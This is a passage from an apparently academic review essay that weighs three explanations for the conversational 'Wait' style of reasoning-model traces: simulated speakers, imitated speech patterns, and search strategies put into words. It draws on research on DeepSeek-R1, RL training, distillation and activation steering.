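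### Role play in language models

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) had already proposed a similar picture of language models in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They compare a chatbot playing a character to a performer in improvised theatre rather than an actor who has studied a part, because the model doesn't settle on one character in advance. At any point, many characters are consistent with the conversation so far, and each new line narrows the range. They call this range a "superposition of simulacra", meaning a probability distribution over simulated characters.

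One way to write the idea down is

p(next token | text) = Σ p(c | text) · p(next token | c, text)

where the sum runs over all the characters c that could be speaking. Suppose that after "so we get 156." two characters are equally likely. One is a careful checker, who would write "Wait" with probability 0.7, and the other is a hasty solver, who would write it with probability 0.1. The model then writes "Wait" with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. If it does, the checker's share rises to 0.35 / 0.4, or about 0.88, and the next words will mostly be the checker's. A definite character can emerge in this way from a trace that began with nobody in particular.

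The equation doesn't show that the model contains any characters, because one can split the same probabilities into a sum like this in many ways. A model that had only learned how often "Wait" follows a suspicious total could also arrive at 0.4. Shanahan and colleagues offer role play as a framing that lets people use words like "belief" and "goal" about a model without mistaking it for a human. This framing doesn't settle whether anything in the network corresponds to the characters.

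Their account also fits a single thinker at least as well as a group. A model playing one person thinking aloud would naturally write "Wait, that can't be right."

### What Kim and colleagues leave open

Kim and colleagues say they are neutral on whether the model simulates a group or a single mind that imagines a group. The idea of a single thinker complicates that neutrality, though they add that the distinction becomes unclear anyway if individual minds develop by simulating interaction with others.

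The two options differ, though, in whether they require separate speakers inside the model. Simulating a group requires one state for the proposer and another for the doubter, while simulating one person may require only a state for that person, depending on what the person is doing. A person who imagines a colleague's objection has the colleague in mind, but a person can notice that 156 isn't 143 without thinking of anyone. The second option therefore includes cases with no separate speakers, so evidence that would satisfy Kim and colleagues need not support the simulated-speakers reading at all.

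Their phrase for what improves reasoning, "implicit simulation", is hard to interpret for a similar reason. It could mean only that nobody set up several models to talk to one another. At one point they write that "behaviourally similar conversations" occur within a single model, which is a claim about output and easy to defend. The phrase could also mean that the speakers exist as hidden states, a much stronger claim. In their discussion they write that the model "appears to reason by simulating internal societies", but also, more cautiously, that the social structure of its reasoning "might not be epiphenomenal", meaning that it might contribute to the reasoning instead of merely accompanying it.

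James Evans made a stronger claim in a public summary of the paper, writing that the models "spontaneously generate internal debates among simulated agents with distinct personalities and expertise". The word "agents" suggests things that act, while the paper mostly uses "perspectives", which can describe passages of text.

In their essay, Evans and colleagues go further, writing that conversational structure "causally accounts for the models' accuracy advantage on hard reasoning tasks". The experiments they rely on, which primed and amplified conversation, used much smaller models than DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, the two that showed the advantage. For those two, Kim and colleagues have only the mediation analysis, which can't establish cause. The essay also claims there is a debating society "inside every reasoning model", though the comparison of traces covered only two. Evans and colleagues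 concede that the exact nature of the behaviour is not yet known.

### Voices that share their mistakes

Even if the speakers are real in the sense this reading requires, they may not help one another as colleagues do. Kim and colleagues cite research in which groups outperform individuals by pooling information and calibrating their confidence. Much of that benefit depends on members knowing different things and making different mistakes, but in a trace, one set of weights generates every voice from the same text.

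A group can be much less likely to catch an error if its members tend to miss the same ones. Suppose three people each overlook a certain kind of error 30% of the time. If their lapses are independent, all three overlook it with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. Now suppose they learned from the same textbook, which causes all three to miss the same 20% of such errors, and each independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each person still misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3 of the errors, but the probability that all three miss an error is now 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, which is just over 0.2. Adding more readers of the same textbook would hardly lower this probability, because they would all miss the same 20%.

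The voices in a trace all come from the same weights, so they share many of the same errors. If the weights encode a false claim about a chemical reaction, the expert who recalls it and the verifier who checks it will both tend to accept it. Random sampling makes the voices a little independent, since a slip in one line may not recur in the next, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the weights produce reliably. The verifier also reads the expert's claim before responding. Kim and colleagues themselves cite studies in which language models go along with a misleading first claim and pass the error on through agreeable exchanges, a problem that also affects debates among separate models.

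They also note that diversity helps groups most when the dissent is authentic. The same network produces both the simulated sceptic and the answer it questions, so the sceptic is more like an appointed devil's advocate than a colleague who really disagrees.

A defender can reply that a model doesn't use everything it has learned at every step. What it retrieves depends on the text so far, so a passage in the manner of a chemist who worries about stability may bring up a fact that a passage in the manner of a planner would not, even though the same weights produce both passages. Kim and colleagues cite experiments that offer a human parallel, in which people who step back from their own point of view reason with less bias, although they gain no new information and only use what they have differently.

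There is little direct evidence for the reply. When Kim and colleagues steered the surprise feature on Countdown puzzles, the traces activated about 391 more expertise-related features than unsteered ones, after adjusting for length. But their judge had classed nearly half of the autoencoder's features (15,436 of 32,768) as expertise-related. It is also unclear what expertise a Countdown puzzle requires beyond arithmetic. The increase could reflect either more varied knowledge or only more varied prose.

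The reply is still plausible, and it narrows the objection. Voices that share weights can't supply knowledge the weights lack, but they may bring out knowledge that the first attempt didn't use. They can also catch mistakes that a second look would reveal without independent information, such as treating 156 as equal to 143. However, neither benefit requires a simulated speaker. The model might recall the same fact after writing "Let me consider stability" as it would by simulating a chemist who cares about stability.

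### What only this reading predicts

Better answers after an objection or a change of approach are therefore compatible with all three readings. To find a prediction unique to the simulated-speakers view, one has to keep the wording and strategy fixed and vary only who is supposed to be speaking.

Suppose the proposer and the doubter in a trace both write "4 × 8 is 32" at comparable points in the search and for the same purpose. If the model simulates them as separate speakers, its internal activity at those words should still differ depending on who is speaking. The activity specific to the doubter should also return when the doubter speaks again, even if the later objection uses none of the earlier vocabulary. On the speech-pattern reading, the activity should depend mostly on the phrase. On the strategy reading, it should depend on the state of the search, such as whether the last total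 missed the target. Researchers can look for these differences with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity.

The simulated-speakers reading requires that speaker states appear in reasoning traces that nobody has labelled, and that they affect the answer. Finding these states when a model reads a play would not be enough, because any capable model presumably has to keep track of the speakers to predict the next line. To test the effect on the answer, a researcher could replace the doubter's state with the proposer's just after the model writes "so we get 156." If this reading is right, the model should then object less often and give more wrong answers, while still multiplying correctly. If the swap changed only the tone and the model still corrected the total, the correction did not depend on the doubter.

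## The view that the model repeats useful speech patterns

A language model can learn when to write "Wait" without representing a speaker. People write "wait", "hmm" and "but" when they work things out in forum answers and chat logs, and much of the newer text on the web comes from models that write the same way. These words appear in recognisable places, such as after a total that looks wrong or before a second attempt. A model that predicts the next token has to learn these places, just as it learns where commas go.

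Reinforcement learning can then make the habit more common. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at some puzzles. It writes "Wait" in 40 of them and succeeds in 16 of those, while 12 of the other 60 succeed. The average reward is 28/100 = 0.28. Attempts with "Wait" succeed 40% of the time, so their average weight in training is 0.40 − 0.28 = 0.12, while the others get 0.20 − 0.28 = −0.08. Training therefore makes the model write "Wait" more often, regardless of why the word correlates with success. The calculation doesn't require a simulated doubter, but it doesn't rule one out either, since one could produce the same numbers.

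The calculation also shows that training cannot strengthen "Wait" if the model never writes it, because no attempt containing the word can earn a reward. The model must first acquire the word some other way, so the origin of the style is important evidence for this reading.

### Where DeepSeek-R1 got its manner

Kim and colleagues attribute the conversational style to reinforcement learning. They write that social reasoning emerges because it reliably produces correct answers, "rather than through explicit human supervision or fine-tuning". DeepSeek's own account contradicts this for DeepSeek-R1, the source of most of their examples.

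*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained the earlier one, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning directly on the base model, rewarding only correct answers and correct formatting. It reasoned well, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand example traces before starting reinforcement learning. To make these examples, the researchers sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept the correct and readable ones, and had human annotators rewrite the reasoning in a "more natural, human conversational style". A language model then rewrote more traces in the same style, using the annotators' versions as examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek chose this style mainly for commercial reasons, since users find first-person thinking more engaging.

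A later round of fine-tuning reinforced the conversational style. Of its roughly 800,000 examples, about 600,000 were reasoning traces sampled from the model that had already learned the style. For other tasks, such as writing, DeepSeek's guidelines for the thinking process specified a conversational tone. One of the printed maths examples begins "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem" and later includes "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps". DeepSeek made its distilled models by fine-tuning on the same examples, so the small Llama-based model that Kim and colleagues steered learned the style by imitation.

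Guo and colleagues write that the vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and don't indicate that the model has acquired human-like intelligence.

They also report that R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I", as its examples did. It's much more likely that the pronoun follows the examples than that it reflects the number of personas. If "we" marked a group of personas, as Kim and colleagues suggest for their small Countdown model, DeepSeek's annotators would have turned a group into a single person while making its text more conversational.

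This history is limited as evidence. Kim and colleagues analysed an updated R1 from May 2025, while Guo and colleagues describe the original. It would be surprising if the update had dropped the style and then relearned it, but Guo and colleagues' account doesn't rule this out. The annotators also started from traces in which R1-Zero already checked and corrected its work, so they changed the wording of the checks but didn't introduce the checking itself. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and the finished R1 scored 79.8%, so most of the mathematical ability was evidently there before the annotators rewrote any traces.

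### What reinforcement learning does on its own

R1-Zero is a better test of the claim by Kim and colleagues, because it never trained on the rewritten traces. It still came to sound more human. Guo and colleagues quote it writing, partway through training, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." They also found that its use of ten reflective words, including "but", "mistake" and "check", rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

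Guo and colleagues take the spike as a sign that the model learned a new form of reflection at that stage. The spike could also be a result of longer responses, which have more room for every word. At step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length of a response, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and responses became much longer. Counts per thousand tokens would help to separate the two explanations.

The model also used these phrases before reinforcement learning started. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 maths problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, and found a fair amount of self-reflection, including "Aha" and "wait". In one answer about Pascal's triangle, the base model writes the stage direction "awkward silence", followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The stage direction does not help solve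 the problem, so the model presumably learned the whole turn from text in which somebody was performing for an audience. The example could also support the view that the model simulates speakers, since awkward silences belong to characters.

The base model may even have learned from other models' reasoning. Guo and colleagues say they added no synthetic data to its training text, but some of the web pages in it contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They also say the base model had seen a significant volume of reasoning traces.

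Liu and colleagues identified another way training can favour wordy traces. The usual form of GRPO, the training method DeepSeek used, divides the weight of each attempt by the attempt's length. If a failed attempt has a weight of −1, each token receives −0.01 when the attempt is 100 tokens long, but only −0.001 when it is 1,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages long failures less strongly than short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed this division and a related adjustment, wrong answers became much shorter. Some verbal padding in reasoning traces may therefore survive training whether or not it helps.

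*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou et al., 2026) provides the broadest evidence on where these speech patterns come from. It measured how often 120 models and training checkpoints write "wait" on maths problems. Eighteen of the models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from base models that lacked the word. Their accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of them still wrote "wait" fewer than 0.05 times per thousand tokens. Of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces, also from bases that lacked the word, 13 adopted it. In OLMo-3, an open model whose intermediate checkpoints are public, the rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand tokens during a middle stage of training that included thinking traces.

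One set of their results bears directly on QwQ-32B, the other reasoning model that Kim and colleagues studied. Several developers have trained models from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B:

| Model | Further training | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning only | Below 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on R1's traces | 3.25 |
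| QwQ-32B | Includes fine-tuning on reasoning traces, according to Kou and colleagues | 4.42 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 91.4% on the maths problems, up from 10.8% for its base model, although the base model scored low partly because the prompt format didn't suit it. Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens, so a model doesn't have to discover the word to solve such problems.

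The exception among the 18 runs was a model trained from Qwen3-4B, which began to write sentences such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here" 0.29 times per thousand tokens. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in the base model, whose training data may have included reasoning traces. The comparison is also observational, since the models differ in more than one respect, and it covers only mathematics and models of up to 32 billion weights.

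Counting "wait" also doesn't measure self-correction. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a replication of R1's training by Xie and colleagues in which the model learned complex self-correction without the human-sounding tone. By contrast, the small model that Kim and colleagues trained on Countdown became more conversational by their judge's count, in traces with lines such as "Again no luck". Reinforcement learning can therefore increase behaviour that a judge labels conversational, even if it rarely adds the word "wait". The claim by Kim and colleagues fits their small model and, to some extent, R1-Zero, but it is wrong as a history of R1. Running their judge on R1-Zero's traces would show how much of the measured style was present before the annotators' rewriting.

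### What a student copies from its teacher

If the conversational manner is a learned pattern, a model should be able to pick it up from examples and benefit from it without deeply understanding them. Lippmann and Yang (2025) tested this in *Style over Substance*. They identified patterns of wording and structure characteristic of successful traces, then built synthetic traces that reproduced those patterns. Student models trained on the synthetic traces did about as well as those trained on traces from a real reasoning model. Students improved even when the researchers altered the synthetic traces to lead to wrong answers.

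The last result supports the speech-pattern reading particularly well, because the students gained from the form of traces whose conclusions were false. But the form included more than vocabulary. A trace in which the model checks a step and then tries an alternative has the structure of a search, and a student may learn to search from it even if the conclusion is false.

Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, compared DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as teacher models. They collected correct traces from both on the same set of about 500,000 maths problems and fine-tuned four base models on each collection. R1's traces often branch into another idea without following it far, while gpt-oss-120b's follow a line of deduction. The fine-tuned models reproduced these patterns. Those trained on R1's traces often got stuck in redundant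 branches, and for all four base models they scored lower than those trained on gpt-oss-120b's traces, by 4.8 to 21 percentage points on average across five tests.

R1's traces were nonetheless easier to imitate. The training loss, the average −log p per token, settled at about 0.2 to 0.3 on R1's traces and around 0.6 on those of gpt-oss-120b. A loss of 0.25 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.25), or about 0.78, for each token, compared with about 0.55 for a loss of 0.6. R1's traces also contained a much larger share of tokens that the students could predict almost perfectly. Those tokens could be stock phrases or routine algebra, so their larger share only weakly supports the idea that R1's writing is formulaic.

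Li and colleagues then deleted random steps from the traces and trained the students again. Deleting steps from R1's traces did little harm and helped on some tests, while deleting them from gpt-oss-120b's traces severely reduced the students' performance. Many of R1's changes of direction were therefore unnecessary for training the students, though they may have helped R1 when it wrote them. Removing the traces with the most frequent branching improved the students' scores by 3.6% on average.

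These results confirm that students copy a teacher's manner, but they don't show that the manner consists only of phrases. A student can learn a way of searching by imitation as easily as a way of talking, so the results are also compatible with the strategy reading.

### Traces that don't fit the problem

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati et al., 2025) argues more generally that R1-Zero-style training rewards the final answer without requiring the tokens before it to mean what they would mean if a person had written them. The tokens look like human thinking because the model learned from human text. They may raise the chance of a correct answer as a well-chosen prompt does, without being steps in an argument. On this view, calling them thoughts leads people to trust the answers too much and to study the wrong things.

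The main experimental support comes from *Beyond Semantics* by Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues (2025), who trained models to find paths through mazes. The training traces recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check whether each step in a model's trace was valid. Models trained on entirely correct traces found more paths than models trained on solutions alone, but they often reached a correct path after an invalid trace.

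The researchers then trained models on traces that belonged to other mazes. In Countdown, this would be like training a model on the working for 143 attached to a puzzle with different numbers and a different target. Performance remained largely the same, and in some cases the models did better on unfamiliar types of maze. Any benefit these models got from writing a trace therefore cannot have depended on training examples whose steps made sense for the problem.

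The maze result is striking, but the models behind it differ greatly from R1. Small models that learn one task from artificial logs have no conversational style to explain, and they lack the broad knowledge that a large model can draw on as it writes. In the second Countdown trace, the remark that 175 is "32 too much" supplies the number that the next step has to make, so it could easily help the model reach the answer. Li and colleagues also provide evidence that the content of traces can matter, since deleting steps from gpt-oss-120b's traces made the students trained on them much worse. Those students are more comparable to R1 than the maze models are, because they had between 7 and 32 billion weights and learned from traces in ordinary language.

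The maze experiments show that a trace can help without being meaningful, at least in small models, but they don't show that the traces of large reasoning models are meaningless.

### Whether "aha" moments improve answers

R1-Zero's "aha moment" passage became famous because it looks like insight. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this impression in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* by searching more than a million traces, from several models and hundreds of training checkpoints, for changes of strategy partway through. Such shifts were rare, did not become more frequent with training, and seldom improved accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's outputs contain self-reflection more often than its base model's do, but that more reflection doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy.

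A low success rate after "Wait" is hard to interpret, because a model may reconsider mostly when it's already likely to fail, just as people who see a doctor are less healthy on average than people who don't. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro partly address this by artificially triggering a reconsideration at points where the model was uncertain, which improved accuracy. This fits the speech-pattern reading well, because the outside prompt helped with no sign of a spontaneous insight.

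Results of this kind also depend on how researchers detect a change of mind. Kou and colleagues compared two LLM judges with human experts on 60 sentences from OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning. The share of sentences that revised earlier work rose from 1.3% to 15.9% by the experts' labels, but fell from 26.0% to 12.9% by one LLM judge's.

The best evidence that "wait" is more than a tic comes from an experiment that needs no judge. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 the beginnings of solutions, some correct and some with an arithmetic error inserted, and checked whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it followed 47.1% of the openings with an error and 19.9% of the correct ones. Afterwards the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. They summarised how well the word separates the two cases with a standard measure from signal detection:

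d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The final value is 0.63 − (−0.66) = 1.29, up from 0.77. The model had become readier to write "wait" in general, but also better at writing it in the right place.

This rules out the simplest version of the speech-pattern reading, at least for OLMo-3. "7 × 8 = 54" looks much like "7 × 8 = 56", so a model that responded only to the surrounding phrases would write "wait" about equally often after either. Something in the model must detect the error. A defender of this reading can count that sensitivity as part of the learned pattern, which still requires no speaker. But the more the pattern depends on detecting errors, the closer this reading comes to the strategy reading. Eventually the two differ only over whether the word or the decision to correct comes first.

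*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that in R1's traces, too, "wait" and "alternatively" often mark places where the model reconsiders what it has written. A pattern copied from training data can still be useful. People also learn the phrase "let me double-check that" from others, and sometimes they do check after saying it.

### What this reading predicts

If the markers are learned patterns, rewording them should have little effect on performance. A model that learned to write "Hold on" in the same places should correct itself about as often as one that writes "Wait". Removing the markers should also have little effect, except where they prompt a correction and no other phrase would prompt it instead. Kou and colleagues cite earlier work in which suppressing such words only slightly reduced the performance of models trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that many occurrences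 contribute little to it.

They also ran an experiment that fits this prediction. They fine-tuned a small maths model on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait", until it wrote the word 7.52 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word did not occur once in about three million tokens, while accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. The traces also became much shorter, but the word disappeared in a control run that allowed longer traces too. By contrast, the OLMo-3 developers' reinforcement learning more than doubled their model's rate of "wait", while a different recipe applied to the same base model did not increase it. How often a model writes the word after reinforcement learning therefore depends on the training recipe as well as on what the model has inherited.

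The other prediction is that a model's style should follow its training data. Suppose researchers fine-tuned two copies of a base model on traces with identical steps, one set worded like a seminar and the other like a laboratory notebook. Each copy should keep the style it was trained on when it solves new problems, and the two should perform about equally well. One model in the survey by Kou and colleagues already fits this prediction. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, which was fine-tuned on reasoning traces, rarely writes "wait" but often begins sentences with "but" or "perhaps".

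This reading would be much less plausible if a model trained only on reasoning written in a single voice, with no conversation, began to write exchanges between distinct voices when rewarded for accuracy alone. Nobody has a capable base model trained this way, because web text contains so much conversation.

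## The view that problem-solving strategies come out worded as conversation

On the strategy reading, a model first chooses each move in its trace and then words it as a person would. OLMo-3 evidently detects an error before it writes "wait", and models may also choose their other moves before putting them into words.

### A search log that reads like an argument

Any solver that proposes, checks, rejects and retries in a single stream of text will produce something like conversational turns. Each rejection has to come between the attempt it rejects and the next one, so attempts and rejections alternate, much as speakers do. The same search wouldn't look like conversation if it were drawn as a tree.

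A small program for Countdown makes the point. Give it the numbers 9, 5 and 2 and the target 8, and require it to use all three numbers. It runs a depth-first search, which means that it follows one choice as far as it can before going back to change that choice. It combines the first two numbers, then combines the result with the third and compares the total with 8. At each stage it adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides, in that order. When every option has failed, it undoes the first step and takes the next one. Its log reads:

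```
CHOOSE 9 + 5 = 14     left: 14, 2
   TEST 14 + 2 = 16   fail
   TEST 14 − 2 = 12   fail
   TEST 14 × 2 = 28   fail
   TEST 14 ÷ 2 = 7    fail
UNDO   9 + 5          left: 9, 5, 2
CHOOSE 9 − 5 = 4      left: 4, 2
   TEST 4 + 2 = 6     fail
   TEST 4 − 2 = 2     fail
   TEST 4 × 2 = 8     match
```

Here is the same log in English:

> Let's start with 9 + 5, which gives 14 and leaves the 2. What about 14 + 2? No, that's 16. 14 − 2? That's 12, so no. 14 × 2? No, 28. Maybe 14 ÷ 2? That's 7, not 8. Wait, there's nothing left to do with 14, so 9 + 5 can't be right. Let's try 9 − 5 instead, which gives 4. 4 + 2? No, 6. 4 − 2? No, that's 2. And 4 × 2? Yes, that's 8.

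The program has no proposer and no critic. Each "No" puts into words a comparison between two numbers, and "Wait" puts into words the end of a list of options. Even so, the wording can easily sound like an eager proposer talking to a critic who turns down six suggestions out of seven. A judge using the definitions of Kim and colleagues would probably record seven instances of question-answering, a conflict at "Wait" and a perspective shift at "Let's try 9 − 5 instead".

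On the simulated-speakers reading, the model represents a reasoner who has doubts. One could also call the program's comparison a critic, since it is a separate part of the program and the rejections would stop without it, but this is a weaker sense of "critic" that would include a thermostat.

The example shows that text like this can come from a search without speakers, but it gives no evidence that R1 searches this way. Latent reasoning models, which do their intermediate work in internal vectors instead of written text, provide some evidence that neural networks can revise an answer without any talk. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which multiple-choice answer such a model favoured at each internal step. It counted a reversal when one answer led for at least three steps in a row and a different one then led for at least three and became the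 final answer. Reversals occurred on 32% of questions, and accuracy was 34% higher on those questions than on the rest. In 72% of the reversals, the model dropped the wrong option that most resembled the question in meaning, compared with 25% expected by chance.

A change in the leading answer may be less deliberate than "backtracking" suggests, and these models differ from R1 in design. Still, the reversals seem to follow a pattern of correcting a superficial first choice, and no conversational phrase could have prompted them.

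### Four habits and two small models

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied how much these strategies matter for learning. They gave two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both models started with low scores. Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate from around step 30, and it ended at about 60% correct, while Llama reached about 30%.

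The researchers suspected that the models already behaved differently before training. They used an LLM judge to count the four cognitive behaviours that Kim and colleagues also count. Qwen showed all four far more often than Llama. Even a Llama model with 70 billion weights rarely backtracked.

To test whether the behaviours caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues "primed" the models by briefly fine-tuning them on 1,000 example solutions before reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples, with instructions to use only certain behaviours. One set contained only backtracking, three paired backtracking with one other behaviour, and one contained all four. Llama improved substantially after priming with backtracking examples, and with the best sets it matched or exceeded Qwen. In the models primed on all four behaviours, reinforcement learning made backtracking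 and verification more common, and subgoal setting and backward chaining less common.

One control set had empty working, and another had placeholder tokens that filled as much space as real working. Llama stayed at about 30% to 35% with both, so room for a longer answer was not enough. In a third set, the examples contained all four behaviours but every solution was wrong. Llama did just as well after priming on these as on the corresponding set that mixed correct and incorrect solutions. As with the altered traces of Lippmann and Yang, an example can end in a wrong answer and still contain sound checks to learn from.

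The priming experiments don't separate strategies from wording, however. Examples that contained backtracking also contained English phrases for it, and the controls contained neither. The experiments lacked a control set of examples full of "Wait" and "Let me check" but with no actual checking.

Another experiment comes a little closer to that control. Gandhi and colleagues had a larger Qwen model rewrite mathematical web pages as a question, a passage of thinking and an answer. They made two collections of 8.3 million tokens each, one from pages rich in the four behaviours and the other from pages with few of them. They say they used first-person language in the thinking passages, apparently in both collections. Llama matched Qwen after training on the first collection and then reinforcement learning, but improved little when the second collection was used instead. A first-person thinking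 style was therefore not enough without the strategies.

Gandhi and colleagues' most useful observation for the strategy reading is that Qwen stopped commenting on its attempts late in training. Earlier it had written comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it just wrote one attempt after another until it reached the target. It still had to recognise a match to stop at the right attempt, so the checking presumably continued without the words. They mention this change only in passing and don't say how often it happened. Kim and colleagues trained the same base model on Countdown and found that conversational behaviour increased over training, so the wording may depend on details of the training run or on what the judge counts.

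### Directions for strategies inside the model

If the model decides on a strategy before wording it, some trace of the decision should appear in its internal activity before the words. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for one in the distilled Llama model that Kim and colleagues also steered. They generated traces for 300 prompts, had GPT-4o mark where the model backtracked, and calculated a direction from two averages:

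v = (mean activity just before backtracking) − (mean activity overall)

The most effective directions came from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. When the researchers added one of these directions to the model's activity, the model backtracked much more often. It also backtracked more than when they added random noise or directions for other kinds of step.

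They then ran the original base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same traces and calculated the direction from its activity instead. This direction worked about as well on the reasoning model, but neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already represents something relevant to backtracking, and fine-tuning caused the reasoning model to use it. It is unclear what the direction represents. Ward and colleagues found it active across much of the text, including places where no backtracking followed, and they also found backtracking where it was inactive. They conclude that it is one of several signals. They tested only one reasoning model.

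Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked how much of a reasoning model's advantage comes from using such strategies at the right time. They compared nine reasoning models with their base models. For each reasoning model, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activity averaged over each sentence, and limited it to 5 to 15 features so that each would cover a broad type of step. They then found a direction in the base model's activity for each type.

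With these parts they built a hybrid. The base model writes the solution while the reasoning model reads along. Where both would write the same next token, nothing happens. Where they disagree, the autoencoder identifies the type of step the reasoning model is taking, and the hybrid steers the base model in the matching direction. They measured how much of the gap in accuracy this closed:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

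On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B 97.2%. The hybrid therefore recovered 26.0 of the 27.7 points separating the other two, or about 94% of the gap. Across four models trained purely by reinforcement learning and three sets of maths problems, the average recovery was about 76%, with steering on only 5% to 12% of tokens. Recovery was lower for the two larger models on the harder sets, at 49% to 60%.

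The method mostly failed for distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11%, but that seems to include QwQ-32B, a model with mixed training. The four distilled models alone average about 8%, and the one based on Llama-3.1-8B recovered essentially nothing. This agrees with Ward and colleagues' finding that steering the base Llama model doesn't make it backtrack. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use strategies it already has, while distillation also changes the strategies themselves. They acknowledge, however, that their way of finding directions may work less well for distilled models.

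Most of the benefit from steering depended on choosing the right strategy, though the wrong one still helped somewhat. In two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, choosing the type of step at random reduced recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and steering in random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model.

Kou and colleagues found that Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B almost never writes "wait", so the steering can't have added a habit of writing "wait" to its base model.

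*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) connects backtracking to confidence. The researchers studied the points at which a model has just proposed an answer and could either stop or reconsider. At each point, they appended a request for the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They used the difference in the model's average activity between high and low ratings as a confidence direction. For comparison, they calculated a commitment direction from the difference in activity between final proposed answers and earlier ones.

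They then pushed the model both ways along each direction. For each direction, the table gives the difference between the two pushes in the probability that the next word is one like "Wait", "But" or "Hmm", and in the stated confidence.

| Model | "Wait" words, confidence direction | "Wait" words, commitment direction | Stated confidence, confidence direction | Stated confidence, commitment direction |
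|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.585 | 0.556 | 4.72 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.645 | 0.641 | 4.29 | 1.22 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.744 | 0.814 | 6.09 | 0.56 |

The confidence direction controls the "Wait" words about as well as a direction made for that purpose, while the commitment direction barely changes the stated confidence. This fits the strategy reading, because a model that is unsure of its answer rechecks it, and a single varying quantity could regulate this without a second reasoner.

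The same traces also contain a lot of checking that appears unnecessary. About 87% of them propose only one distinct answer, yet the models propose an answer about eight times per trace on average. When Cheng and colleagues steered the models towards confidence, starting from a proposal partway through the trace, the models made about four fewer proposals and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens, with little loss of accuracy. Models that checked only when they needed to would not show this pattern, so habit probably accounts for some of the checking.

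### Whether the directions track words

These "strategy" directions may represent particular words rather than strategies. Ward and colleagues measured backtracking as the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", so a direction that only produced those words would have scored well. Venhoff and colleagues fitted their directions to predict the reasoning model's next token. Cheng and colleagues measured the probability of particular words, at least in their first test.

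Steering alone can't settle this. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes between showing that a direction is a control handle, which reliably changes behaviour, and showing that the model itself uses that direction to represent a concept. The second claim needs more support, such as evidence that the direction has the same effect on different kinds of text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) similarly requires that a single reasoning feature not respond to words like "therefore" where no reasoning takes place.

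Two studies offer some answers to the objection. Ward and colleagues checked which tokens their base-model direction would favour if it fed straight into the model's output, and "wait" and "but" were not among them. This rules out the direction promoting those words directly, though later layers could still convert it into them. Cheng and colleagues found a similar confidence direction when they asked for a rating from 1 to 100 or a choice of "low", "medium" or "high", so it doesn't depend on particular digits. The confidence direction also affects the number of proposals, which involves more than a single next word.

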